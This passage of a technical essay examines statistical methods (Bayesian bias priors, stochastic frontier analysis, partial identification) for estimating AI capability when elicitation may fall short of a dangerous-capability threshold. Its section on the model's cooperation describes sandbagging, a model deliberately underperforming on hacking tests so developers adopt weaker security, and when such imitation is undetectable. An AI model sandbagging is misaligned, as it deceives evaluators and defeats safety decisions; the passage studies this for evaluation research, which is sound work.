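(prior density of C at c) × (prior density of B at c − L₀)

For example, when L₀ = 0, the posterior density at a capability of 1.5 is proportional to the product of the prior densities of capability and shortfall, each evaluated at 1.5.

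Econometricians have studied the same structure for decades. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) traces it to a 1998 paper by Dale Poirier. Each observation is the quantity of interest plus an error whose average is unknown, so we can estimate the sum of the quantity and the average error from the data, but not either one alone. A shared shortfall is a negative average error of this kind.

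### Two analysts with the same scores

Suppose unlimited testing in the four-evaluator example has shown that L is exactly 0, which means an average success rate of 50%. For now, we ignore the differences between evaluators. Both analysts give C a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which covers success rates from about 2% to 98%. They also give B a normal prior with standard deviation 0.5, but the first expects a shortfall of m = 0.5 logits and the second expects 1.5.

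Since L is 0, C equals B, and the posterior density of C is the product of two normal densities, one centred on 0 and the other on m. Such a product is again normal, and its mean weights each centre by its *precision*, the reciprocal of its variance. The precisions are 1/4 = 0.25 for the prior on C and 1/0.25 = 4 for the bias prior, so

mean of C = (0.25 × 0 + 4 × m)/4.25 = 0.94m

standard deviation of C = 1/√4.25 = 0.485

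The first analyst's mean is 0.47, which corresponds to a success rate of 62%, and the second's is 1.41, which corresponds to 80%. The first analyst therefore gives the model a 3% chance of exceeding the 80% threshold, while the second gives it 52%, even though they agree about every score that anyone has recorded or could record in this pool.

For any level L, the mean of C is 0.94 × (L + m), where m is the expected shortfall. Raising m by one logit therefore raises the estimate as much as observing the model perform one logit better. Changing m only requires editing a configuration file, whereas the observation would take hundreds of tasks.

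A normal bias prior also puts some probability (16% in the first analyst's prior) on negative shortfalls, which the definition of B excludes. Cutting off the negative part raises the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 3.0% to 3.5%, but a prior that starts at zero is easier to defend. The simplest such prior is the exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. With a flat prior on C and L = 0, the posterior of C equals the bias prior, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is e^(−1.39/μ), where μ is the mean of the bias prior.

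The following table compares these choices. Success rates are those at the posterior mean of C.

| Bias prior | Prior on C | Posterior mean of C | Success rate | Chance of exceeding 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5 | normal, SD 2 | 0.47 | 62% | 3% |
| Normal, mean 1.5 | normal, SD 2 | 1.41 | 80% | 52% |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | flat | 0.50 | 62% | 6% |
| Exponential, mean 1.5 | flat | 1.50 | 82% | 40% |
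| Exponential, mean 0.5 | normal, SD 2 | 0.45 | 61% | 4% |
| Exponential, mean 1.5 | normal, SD 2 | 0.93 | 72% | 23% |
| Flat above zero | normal, SD 2 | 1.60 | 83% | 49% |

The posterior depends mostly on the mean of the bias prior, but also on its shape. With a mean of 1.5, the normal prior gives a higher chance that capability exceeds 80% than the exponential prior does, because the exponential puts much of its probability near zero. The order reverses for a threshold of 95%, where the exponential prior with a flat prior on C gives 14% and the normal prior gives less than 0.1%. A decision about very high capability therefore depends on the tail of the bias prior, and few people have a considered opinion about that tail.

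The bottom row is for an analyst who tries to stay neutral by treating all non-negative shortfalls as equally plausible. The posterior of C is then its prior with everything below 0 removed, which is a case of the general result Jiang proves. The 49% is the share of the remaining prior that lies above 1.39, so the answer under this bias prior depends on the prior on C. If both priors are flat, the posterior is spread evenly over an infinite range and no probabilities exist.

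### What more evaluators add

So far L has been known exactly. With only the four evaluators, the average level has a standard error of about 0.09. Under a flat prior on C and a normal bias prior with standard deviation 0.5, the variances of the two sources of uncertainty add:

standard deviation of C = √(0.5² + 0.09²) = 0.51

The posterior standard deviation of C is 0.51 with four evaluators and would be 0.50 with infinitely many. About 97% of the posterior variance with four evaluators comes from the bias prior, so adding evaluators can reduce it very little. If m is 1.5, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 59% in both cases. Evidence that halved the standard deviation of the bias prior would reduce the standard deviation of C to 0.27 with the same four evaluators. That evidence has to come from elicitation experiments, not from more scores of the same kind.

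The differences between evaluators do add information, because evaluator 4's level of 0.20 sets a minimum for C, apart from sampling error. Unlimited data would determine these differences as well as L, and the limiting posterior of B is its prior conditional on both. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, describes this as indirect learning, in which the data determine one quantity and that quantity limits the values another can take. Jiang's rule for such limits is that combining data sets means taking the overlap of their identified sets. Here each evaluator shows that C is at or above the level that evaluator found, so the overlap of the four ranges starts at the highest level.

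Removing shortfalls below 0.20 from the exponential priors raises the chance of exceeding 80% from 6% to 9% when the prior mean is 0.5, and from 40% to 45% when it is 1.5. This adds information about B, but only by ruling out small shortfalls.

### Why the posterior of B can move without evidence about B

In the first two rows of the table, the posterior means of B are 0.47 and 1.41, because B equals C when L is 0. The prior means were 0.5 and 1.5. The decreases come entirely from the prior on C, though an analyst might mistake them for evidence from the scores that the shortfall is slightly smaller than expected.

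A narrower prior on C makes the effect much larger. Suppose the second analyst, who expects a shortfall of 1.5, gives C a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2. The posterior mean of B falls from 1.5 to 0.75, its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the chance that the model exceeds the threshold drops from 52% to 4%. The likelihood still gives C = 0, B = 0 and C = 1.5, B = 1.5 exactly the same support, even though a plot of the prior and posterior of B would look like ordinary learning from data.

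L and B are dependent even though the analyst's priors on C and B are independent. If C is probably near 0, the analyst will infer a larger shortfall from a lower level. When both priors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior mean of B is (1.5 − L)/2. The estimated shortfall would then be 1.25 for a model that solves 27% of its tasks and 0.25 for one that solves 73%, even if the same team had tested both in the same way.

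Dennis Lindley described this in 1971, in a passage quoted in Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*. Lindley wrote that if the likelihood does not involve a parameter, the distribution of that parameter given all the others is the same before and after the data. Its marginal distribution, which averages over the others, will usually change, and it can change a great deal if the prior strongly links the parameters. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, count this among the attractions of the Bayesian approach, because data can then inform us about a parameter that the likelihood alone does not determine.

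They are right if the link reflects real knowledge. Suppose a developer has trained several models of nearly the same size on nearly the same data, and extensive work has put their capability at around 1.5. The developer could reasonably give a new model's capability a prior with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.3. If the new model then shows a level of only 0, poor elicitation is a natural explanation. With a bias prior of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the posterior mean of B rises to 1.24, and the model has a 28% chance of exceeding the threshold. This inference is sound, but it depends on the belief that the new model resembles the others. It would fail if the training run had gone wrong and the new model were weak.

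Many analysts have no such knowledge and give C a moderately narrow prior because it helps the software converge. To see how much that prior affects the posterior of B, they can refit the model with a very wide prior on C. The posterior of B should then match its prior, except where the scores exclude small shortfalls. If the two still differ elsewhere, either the statistical model contains another assumption that links B to the scores or the code has a mistake.

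### Whether a Bayesian should worry about identification

Lindley introduced the passage by remarking that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010) note that the remark became famous and contributed to a long controversy. It is correct in one sense. If the priors are *proper*, meaning that their probabilities sum to one, the posterior always exists, and an analyst can calculate means, intervals and expected losses from it. Classical methods choose the single best-fitting value, so they cannot settle on one when many values fit equally well.

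According to Florens and Simoni, Joseph Kadane observed in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians and for everyone else. A prior makes it possible to calculate an answer but does not change what the data determine. Florens and Simoni add that in models with a fixed number of parameters, as here, a prior can make an unidentified parameter identified only by putting all its probability on one value, as setting B to zero does. They call the resulting identification "completely artificial".

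In *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, Andrew Gelman (2014) prefers to treat identification as a matter of degree. He suggests measuring how much information the data supply about a quantity by how far its posterior is from its prior. This measure gives a reasonable answer for C. In the example with two analysts, the standard deviation of C falls from 2 to 0.485, so the scores rule out most of the range that either analyst thought possible. Calling C "not identified" without reporting this reduction would hide how much the analysts learned.

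In the comments on Gelman's post, the statistician Radford Neal defended the usual definition, which depends on neither the prior nor the particular data. Gelman replied that Bayesians might do best to abandon the word, though he still thought the useful question was how much the data reveal.

For a capability threshold, the usual definition is more helpful. By Gelman's measure, both analysts have learned the same large amount about C, yet one gives the model a 3% chance of passing the threshold and the other 52%. They would also appear to have learned something about B, although that change came from the prior on C. Anyone using the measure should therefore also check whether the estimates of two people with different bias priors would move closer together as data arrive. In this example, the difference between the analysts' means shrinks from 1 to 0.94 and then stays there.

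### What the credible intervals leave out

*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, Bayesian intervals built from the most probable values leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond its edges to allow for sampling error.

Suppose again that the average level is 0 and the only restriction is that B cannot be negative. The identified set for C is then everything from 0 upwards, or success rates from 50% to 100%. Under a flat prior on C and an exponential bias prior with mean 0.5, the 90% Bayesian interval runs from 0 to 1.15, or from 50% to 76%. This interval excludes the 80% threshold, although success rates above the threshold fit the scores just as well as those inside the interval. If the bias prior has a mean of 1.5, the interval extends to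 97%. A frequentist 95% set based on the four evaluators would run from about −0.15 upwards without limit. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting any Bayesian interval together with an estimate of the identified set and information about the prior within that set.

Gustafson's work shows how such a credible interval can fail. In an identified model, a 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated large studies, whatever that value is. In a partially identified model, the interval settles on a fixed range as data accumulate, so for any given true values its long-run success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that range contains the truth. The 95% is still correct on average if the true values vary across studies according to the prior.

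With a flat prior on C and a normal bias prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the limiting 95% interval runs from L − 0.48 to L + 1.48. It contains the true capability whenever the shared shortfall is below 1.48. If the shortfall is 1.5, the interval based on the four evaluators, which is slightly wider and moves a little from sample to sample, would contain the true capability about half the time. That would fall to about one time in seven with a hundred evaluators and to never with unlimited evaluators, because more data narrow the interval around a centre that is one logit too low.

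Scores that match the analyst's expectations do not make the interval less likely to fail. Gustafson proves that among all cases with the same value of an identified quantity, a limiting 95% interval fails in 5%, however surprising that value is. In our example, whether the interval fails depends on how unusual the shortfall is under the bias prior, and a model that performs exactly as predicted is just as likely to have an unusual shortfall as one that performs far better or worse.

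### When the shape of the posterior helps

If the data reveal only a range, someone could reasonably report the endpoints of that range and ignore the Bayesian distribution over it. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (Neath and Samaniego, 1997) asks whether and when Bayesian answers to such problems are worthwhile. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) tests the value of the distribution's shape by measuring the density that the posterior would assign to the true value with unlimited data. It compares this density with those from two simpler alternatives, a uniform distribution over the identified range and the original prior truncated to that range.

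His first example is a randomised trial in which some people ignore their assigned treatment. The average effect in the whole population depends partly on how people who never take the treatment would have fared with it, and no amount of trial data can show that. His second example is the effect of an environmental exposure on disease in people with a particular gene. The data link genes to disease, but exposure is known only as an overall rate in the population.

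In both examples the limiting posterior had a higher density at the true value, typically by 10% to 15% according to Gustafson. The full differences in his tables imply gains of 12% over the uniform distribution and 18% over the cut-off prior in the trial, and 21% and 17% in the gene example.

He then asked where the gain came from. Two sets of true values can produce the same identified range but different limiting posteriors within it, so data can sometimes provide information beyond the range. This extra information raised the density by only 2.4% in the trial and 0.3% in the gene example. The rest of the gain came from using the prior well once the range was known. With a single level L, the extra information is zero because L and the range determine each other, so any advantage of the posterior of C over its identified set comes from the priors.

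Gustafson's comparison draws the true values from the same prior that the analyst uses, which guarantees that the posterior does better than the uniform distribution. To test how sensitive this result is, he varied the true distribution in the trial example and found that the posterior kept its advantage even under a fairly extreme change. But he changed only the proportions of people who follow or ignore their assignment, which the data reveal, and left the unobserved outcomes with the distribution that the analyst had assumed. His test therefore doesn't show whether the advantage remains when the bias prior is wrong.

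To calculate how much a wrong bias prior matters for the two analysts, we use a flat prior on C and suppose that true shortfalls follow the second analyst's prior, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. We add a third analyst who cannot decide between the other two and uses a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. On the same measure, the second analyst's density at the true value is typically 0.48, the third's is 0.31, and the first's is 0.07. The correct narrow prior therefore gives a density 56% higher than the wide prior does, and the incorrect narrow prior gives one 79% lower. If the first analyst is right instead, the first and second analysts' figures swap.

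A narrow bias prior therefore needs evidence that it is centred in the right place. Without that evidence, the wide prior is safer, and an analyst can also use a range of priors instead of one.

### A prior under which elicitation was perhaps sufficient

Evaluators often believe that they probably elicited a model's full capability but cannot be sure. A bias prior concentrated near zero represents this belief imperfectly, because it treats large shortfalls as almost impossible. A *mixture prior* represents it more directly by giving some probability to B being exactly zero and spreading the rest over positive shortfalls. Gustafson's 2020 paper studies priors of this kind, which give some probability to an assumption that would identify the target.

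His main example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative tests, 52 positive tests and 36 missing results. The survey determines how common HIV is only if results are missing at random, meaning that infected people were as likely as uninfected people to have a missing result. This assumption cannot be tested with the survey data, because doing so would require the missing results.

Gustafson nonetheless obtained a *Bayes factor* of 3.73 in favour of the assumption that results were missing at random. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the observed data, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Here it raised the probability of the assumption from 50% to 79%.

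This apparent evidence comes from the priors on a different quantity, the proportion of missing results. Without the assumption, Gustafson used a standard "neutral" prior that makes a proportion near one half most likely, while his prior with the assumption treats all proportions as equally likely. In large samples, the Bayes factor for the assumption is 1/(6p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion missing. Only 4.6% of the survey's results were missing, which is more probable under the second prior. If half had been missing, the Bayes factor would have been 0.67 and would have counted against the assumption. Neither Bayes factor is evidence about whether infected people were more likely to have a missing result.

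Something similar happens with elicitation. Suppose all four evaluators had found exactly 50%, so that their differences did not already rule out B = 0. An analyst assigns a probability of one half to B = 0 and one half to B following an exponential distribution with mean 1.5. With the same flat prior on C in both cases, the Bayes factor is 1 for every possible set of scores, so the probability that elicitation was sufficient stays one half no matter how many scores the analyst collects. The chance that the model exceeds the 80% threshold is 20%, half of the 40% under the exponential prior alone.

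If C instead has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the Bayes factor depends on the score. The probability that elicitation was sufficient goes from 50% to 57% if the model solves half the tasks, to 67% if it solves 88%, and to 43% if it solves 12%. A high score seems to be evidence of sufficient elicitation because this prior makes very high capability unlikely, so the model is less likely to have much hidden capability.

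Gustafson found both patterns among his other examples. In one, an analyst thinks they may know how common a background characteristic is in the population, and no data set can change the odds that they are right. In another, an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a medical outcome was recorded without error. That probability can approach 100% with unlimited data but can never fall below 42%, even if the records contain many errors.

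He also measured how such priors affect estimates by comparing the root mean squared error in large samples under the mixture prior and under a prior that never makes the assumption. "Warranted" means the true values follow the mixture, so the assumption holds in some cases, and "unwarranted" means it never holds.

| Assumption that perhaps holds | Change in error if warranted | Change in error if unwarranted |
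|---|---|---|
| HIV results are missing at random | −16% | +12% |
| A population share is known, or an effect is the same in all groups | −3.5% | +1.9% |
| Outcomes are recorded without error | −25% | +45% |

For elicitation, the same calculation uses a flat prior on C and a mixture prior on B, with even odds that B = 0 and an exponential distribution otherwise. The result is a 13% reduction if the mixture is warranted and a 12% increase if it is not, whatever the mean of the exponential distribution. On this measure, the possible gain from saying that elicitation was perhaps sufficient seems about equal to the possible loss.

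Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a decision about dangerous capabilities usually should not. The mixture lowers the average estimate of C by half the mean of the exponential distribution, or 0.75 logits when that mean is 1.5. If elicitation was never sufficient, the analyst will report a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold when the correct figure is 40%. That difference comes entirely from the 50% weight on sufficient elicitation, and under a flat prior on C, no score from the pool can change that weight.

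## Judging assumptions that seem to identify the shortfall

An analyst who writes down a bias prior can see what they have assumed about B. Other modelling choices fix B less visibly. Software that includes one of them returns a definite estimate of the shortfall, often with a narrow interval, which shrinks as evaluators are added. The estimate is consistent with the proof that scores determine only C − B, because each of these choices adds a restriction that the proof did not assume. The estimate is only as reliable as that restriction, so the analyst needs to know whether any scores could be inconsistent with it.

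### A one-sided distribution of shortfalls

A shortfall can only lower an evaluator's result, whereas sampling error moves it in either direction. Economists have used the same contrast since the 1970s to estimate how much firms could produce if they wasted nothing. The method is called *stochastic frontier analysis*. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, wrote a firm's output as

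output = frontier + noise − inefficiency

The frontier is the most a firm could normally produce from its inputs. The noise, which covers weather, luck and measurement error, is symmetric around zero, while inefficiency is zero or positive. If we replace firms with evaluators and the frontier with capability, the equation gives the level an evaluator finds as capability plus sampling error minus that evaluator's shortfall.

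Noise spreads the results equally in both directions, but inefficiency stretches them downwards, so the method infers the amount of inefficiency from how lopsided the results are. It needs a distribution for inefficiency to do this. Aigner and colleagues mainly used the *half-normal*, a normal distribution centred on zero with its negative half folded over onto the positive side. If the original normal distribution has standard deviation s, the half-normal has

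mean = 0.80s, variance = 0.36s², third central moment = 0.22s³

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is zero for symmetric noise, so an analyst can estimate s from the third central moment of the results without knowing how noisy they are. An analyst who knows the noise variance can instead subtract it from the variance of the results and estimate s from the remainder. In both cases the estimated frontier is the average result plus 0.80s.

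The four evaluators' levels have a variance of 0.021 after we subtract sampling error. If their shortfalls follow a half-normal distribution, s is 0.24, the mean shortfall is 0.19, and the model's capability is 0.19, or a success rate of 55%. A hundred evaluators who differed as much would give a 95% interval from about 54% to 56%.

Adding 1.0 to every shortfall and to the model's capability leaves every level, the variance and the third central moment unchanged, but the success rate at full capability becomes 77%. The table shows four distributions that reproduce both the average level and the variance.

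| Distribution of shortfalls | Mean shortfall | Success rate at full capability |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, starting at 0 | 0.19 | 55% |
| Exponential, starting at 0 | 0.145 | 54% |
| Half-normal, starting at 1 | 1.19 | 77% |
| Exponential, starting at 1 | 1.145 | 76% |

Choosing between the half-normal and the exponential changes the answer by one percentage point, while choosing where the distribution starts changes it by 22. With several hundred evaluators, the data could show that the half-normal has the wrong shape, but no number of evaluators would show where the distribution starts. *Assignment at the Frontier* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2025) points out that adding a constant to every loss leaves all central moments unchanged. Aigner and colleagues had already noted that ordinary regression estimates every coefficient of the frontier correctly except the constant term. In our example,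 the constant term is C, the only coefficient we want to estimate.

More flexible software does not help. *Gaussian processes*, which are priors over whole curves, can fit frontiers of almost any form. When several frontiers fit the data equally well, such a prior can favor one but "cannot establish structural identification by itself", according to *Gaussian Process Stochastic Frontiers with Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2026).

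**Small samples.** Even if the shortfalls start at zero, a small pool gives a poor estimate of how lopsided they are. The four levels happen to be symmetric around their mean, so their third central moment is exactly zero. An analyst who estimated s from that moment would find no shortfall and a capability of 50%, whereas the variance gave 55%.

*Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models* (Simar and Wilson, 2005) used data simulated with half-normal inefficiency to measure how often the method fails by chance when its assumed model is correct. When s equalled the standard deviation of the noise, 39% of samples with 25 observations and 30% of samples with 100 were skewed in the wrong direction. For such samples, maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, estimates inefficiency to be zero. Standard 95% intervals for mean inefficiency contained the true value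 in only 65% of the samples with 100 observations.

In the four-evaluator example, s² is about six times the noise variance, which makes the lopsidedness easier to see. With 25 observations, Simar and Wilson's rates were 32% when this ratio was 2 and 11% when it was 10. Few AI models have even 25 independent evaluators.

Results can also be skewed in the wrong direction because inefficiency is widespread. *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis* (Papadopoulos and Parmeter, 2023) describes heavily regulated markets where most firms are very inefficient and only a few come near the frontier. Something similar could easily happen with elicitation. Suppose nine evaluators use the same weak scaffold and find a level of 0, while a tenth has a much better scaffold and finds a level of 1. The long tail is at the top, so the half-normal model estimates no shortfall and puts capability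 at the average of 0.1, even though nine of the ten evaluators fell short by at least a full logit.

Simar and Wilson advise researchers who find the wrong lean to collect more data and not to treat the lean as evidence against the model. Papadopoulos and Parmeter reply that it may well be such evidence, and they suspect that researchers quietly abandon these samples. In a 1992 study, 27% of 1,318 industry samples leaned the wrong way, but Papadopoulos and Parmeter know of only two applied papers since 1997 that report the problem. Readers of such an estimate should therefore ask which other data sets and distributions the analyst tried.

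The spread among evaluators does support a weaker conclusion that needs no particular distribution. Ben-Moshe and Genesove prove that the mean loss is at least

(σ/2) × (√(γ² + 4) − γ)

where σ here is the standard deviation of the losses and γ their *skewness*, the third central moment divided by σ³. For the four evaluators, σ is 0.145 and γ is 0, so the mean shortfall is at least 0.145, if we trust a skewness estimated from four numbers. The formula sets no upper limit, and adding 1.0 to every shortfall would not change its result.

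### The assumption that someone reached the ceiling

A more direct approach is to assume that at least one evaluator elicited the model's full capability. The model's capability is then the highest level any evaluator found, which in our example is evaluator 4's 0.20, or 55%. Even without this assumption, the best score is a lower bound on capability. The assumption makes it an upper bound too, which is needed to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

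Ben-Moshe and Genesove call the formal version *assignment at the frontier*. It requires some losses in the population to be arbitrarily close to zero. Since each level is C − b and the smallest b is zero, the highest level must be C. Half-normal and exponential distributions that start at zero also include this assumption, because both give small losses a positive probability.

If the smallest loss is above zero but the same for all inputs, the data determine the frontier's shape but not its height. If the smallest loss varies with the inputs, the data don't determine the shape either. For AI models, differences between the best scores therefore equal the differences in capability only if the best evaluator of each model fell short by the same amount.

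A single higher score can refute the assumption. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of memory error on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The rise from 5% to 71% is 3.8 logits, nearly three times the 1.39 logits between our four evaluators' average and the 80% threshold.

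No score can confirm the assumption in the same way, because a long series of attempts to improve a result would also fail if everyone lacked the same technique. Barnett and Thiergart write that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation is optimal.

Analysts can still check whether their estimates contradict something that must be true. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest checking whether an estimated frontier has a form that economic theory rules out. For AI models, any method allowed under a limit of 100,000 tokens per task is also allowed under a limit of a million, so capability under the larger limit cannot be lower. If the best score under the larger limit is clearly lower, nobody has elicited the model's full capability at that limit. Scores that rise with the limit don't show that elicitation was complete, since they could all be too low by the same amount.

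Sampling error causes a separate problem, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. If four evaluators all had a true level of 0 and a sampling error of 0.10, their best result would average 0.10. With a hundred evaluators, it would average 0.25, or a success rate of 56%. Analysts who treat the best result as capability should therefore correct for the number of evaluators.

The assumption can also enter through a software setting. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's estimator becomes unstable when few observations lie near the frontier. Applied to Colombian food manufacturers, it fitted the shape of the data well but implied implausibly large average inefficiency. They stabilised it by requiring a minimum share of the fitted distribution to lie near zero loss, such as 4% with 25 effective observations. The constrained and unconstrained fits had similar shapes but very different means.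 The constraint is reasonable if efficient firms exist. But an evaluator who copies it into an elicitation model assumes the disputed claim that at least 4% of evaluation teams come close to the ceiling.

The assumption is safe when the stated class of methods is a short list, such as three scaffolds with two token budgets, and evaluators have run all six combinations on enough tasks. The best result is then, by definition, the model's capability within that class, but it does not predict what a determined user could achieve with a seventh combination.

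### Failures on easy tasks

The proof that scores determine only C − B assumes that a shortfall acts exactly like lower capability. Some elicitation faults act differently. If the evaluator's software garbles one answer in ten, the model loses 10% of its successes on every task, however easy. With a fixed failure share f, the equation becomes

success rate = (1 − f) × σ(C − B − D)

On very easy tasks the sigmoid is close to 1, so the success rate is close to 1 − f. The table compares the two kinds of fault for a model with capability 0.

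| Task difficulty | No fault | 10% of attempts fail | Additive shortfall of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| −2 | 88% | 79% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% | 5% |

On 400 tasks with difficulty −5, the model would fail about 42 times in the middle case and about 7 times with the additive shortfall, so the evaluator can detect the fixed failure share. But a fully elicited model with a capability of −1 would get the same scores as in the last column, on these tasks and on all others.

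The four evaluators used only tasks with difficulty 0, so their 50% could come from a model that is exactly at the 80% threshold and loses a fraction f = 37.5% of its successes to faults. Such a model would solve only 62% of tasks with difficulty −5. If the evaluators ran those tasks and found a success rate of 99%, f could be at most about 1%, and correcting for it would raise the 50% only to about 51%. That would rule out fixed failures as the reason for a large shortfall, but not an additive shortfall B of 1.5 in a model with a capability of 1.5, which would also solve 99% of the easy tasks. An analyst who reports the estimate of f as "the elicitation shortfall" therefore omits any additive shortfall B.

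A model can also succeed on most easy tasks despite faults that do more damage as tasks get longer. If a tool fails once in every hundred steps and each failure ruins the attempt, it ruins about 10% of attempts at ten-step tasks and 63% at hundred-step tasks. A token limit may not affect short tasks. Failures on easy tasks also need not come from poor elicitation. If a tenth of the tasks have wrong answer keys, no scaffold will recover those points.

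We can learn how a fault varies with difficulty only if the same evaluator runs both easy and hard tasks with the same set-up. Ben-Moshe and Genesove give an example from production where a loss that grows with a firm's inputs produces the same data as a loss that happens to be larger at firms with more inputs. Likewise, if one team runs only the easy tasks and another only the hard ones, a larger shortfall on the hard tasks could come from the tasks or from the team.

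### The model's cooperation

A shortfall can come from the model as well as the evaluators, because a model may *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that recognises a test of its hacking ability and does badly on purpose, so that its developer adopts weaker security than the model's real ability calls for. Most capability estimates rely on the assumption, usually unstated, that this does not happen.

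Suppose a model with a capability of 2 gives each possible answer to every task with the same probability as a model with a capability of 0. Every set of results is then equally probable for both models. Both solve 99% of the easiest tasks in the table above, 50% of the tasks of difficulty 0 and 12% of the hardest. Testing at other difficulties would not reveal the difference in capability, nor would looking at the spread among evaluators or the best score.

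This argument covers only exact imitation and does not show that any real model could achieve it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, tries to establish when such imitation is possible in principle. It describes both the model and its evaluator by the inputs each can tell apart. Its axiom is that a system gives the same reply to any two inputs it cannot tell apart. The axiom also excludes any memory carried over from one question to the next.

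Mahran illustrates the theory with twenty worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and contains either valid or flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final answers. Only one of the first two examinees can see whether the reasoning is valid, but both can return a solution with the right final answer every time, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. A third examinee misreads 8 as 3. It must give the same reply to 8 and 3, so it fails on at least one of them.

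In general, passing an evaluator's tests establishes only a minimum for what a model can distinguish. A model that lacks one of the evaluator's distinctions will fail if it is tested on the two inputs it can't tell apart. A model that makes all of the evaluator's distinctions can pass any test the evaluator is able to grade, as long as each question has an acceptable reply, without revealing any finer distinctions it can make.

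The bound concerns *discrimination*, the ability to tell inputs apart, which is narrower than capability. Mahran proves that discrimination is necessary for competence at a task but stresses that it is not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input can tell all inputs apart but cannot solve anything. The theory therefore gives no value or range for C on the logit scale. It also treats perception as all-or-nothing and assumes that the evaluator can test every relevant input, which is impossible in practice. It shows that a suitable pattern of replies exists, but not that a given model could compute it or would produce it.

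Scores can be evidence that a model is not cooperating if it imitates a less capable model imperfectly, but only with a further assumption about how honest models behave. Mahran points out that any pattern of replies could also come from some system that hides nothing. Odd mistakes therefore suggest sandbagging only if the evaluator knows which mistakes an honest weak model makes. Treating failure itself as a warning sign would be worse, because under complete testing it would flag every honest model weaker than the evaluator and miss every model that successfully posed as the evaluator's equal.

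Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. When a model exactly imitates one that lacks the ability, this follows from the equal likelihoods, without the theory of perception. Mahran also predicts that eliciting a model harder will not make its concealment easier to detect. This prediction is less secure because it applies only to concealment that survives the extra elicitation, and Mahran acknowledges that prompting and fine-tuning have restored abilities that researchers had trained models to hide. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the result about exact imitation no longer applies. Experiments on models with a known hidden ability can measure how much of that ability fine-tuning recovers.

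## Bounding capability without a strong bias prior

The half-normal distribution and the assumption that someone reached the ceiling each give a single value for capability only by adding a claim that scores cannot confirm. An analyst can instead make weaker assumptions and report every capability value consistent with those assumptions and the scores. Economists call this *partial identification*.

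In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski explains bounding with the example of missing data, a problem he first analysed this way in 1989. In the HIV survey that Gustafson used, 52 of the 787 people tested positive and 36 had no result. If none of the 36 was infected, the group's infection rate was 6.6%, and if all were, it was 11.2%. This range requires no assumption about why results are missing. Assuming they are missing at random narrows it to a single figure, 6.9%, but that figure is only as credible as the assumption.

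Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which states that inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. His method therefore adds assumptions one at a time, weakest first, and reports the identified set after each. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes this progression as central to his approach. A reader who rejects an assumption can still use the results from before it was added.

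The table does this for the four evaluators. For now it treats their measured levels as exact.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Capability (logits) | Success rate at full capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | any value | 0% to 100% |
| No shortfall is negative | at least 0.20 | 55% to 100% |
| Evaluator 4's shortfall is at most 1.0 | 0.20 to 1.20 | 55% to 77% |
| Every shortfall is at most 1.0 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 55% to 69% |
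| Every shortfall is at most 0.4 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Every shortfall is at most 0.3 | no value | none |

### A lower bound from the best score

If no shortfall is negative, the highest score, evaluator 4's 55%, gives a lower bound on capability once it is lowered to correct for the luck that helped make it the highest.

An analyst who had only evaluator 4's result could subtract 1.645 standard errors from it, which gives a lower limit of 51% that fails in 5% of samples. Taking the highest of four such limits fails more often. If all four evaluators had elicited the model's full capability, at least one limit would exceed it in about 19% of samples. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% failure rate by the number of evaluators, leaving 1.25% for each. The analyst then subtracts 2.24 standard errors, and the highest limit becomes 0.20 − 0.225 = −0.02 logits, or about 49%. The correction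 remains valid even if the evaluators' errors are related because they used the same tasks.

The correction also grows with the number of evaluators, and with a hundred the analyst has to subtract 3.29 standard errors. The analyst can subtract less by picking the best set-up and running it again on fresh tasks. If evaluator 4's set-up solved 55% of 400 new tasks, those tasks alone would support a lower limit of 51%, with no correction for having picked that set-up.

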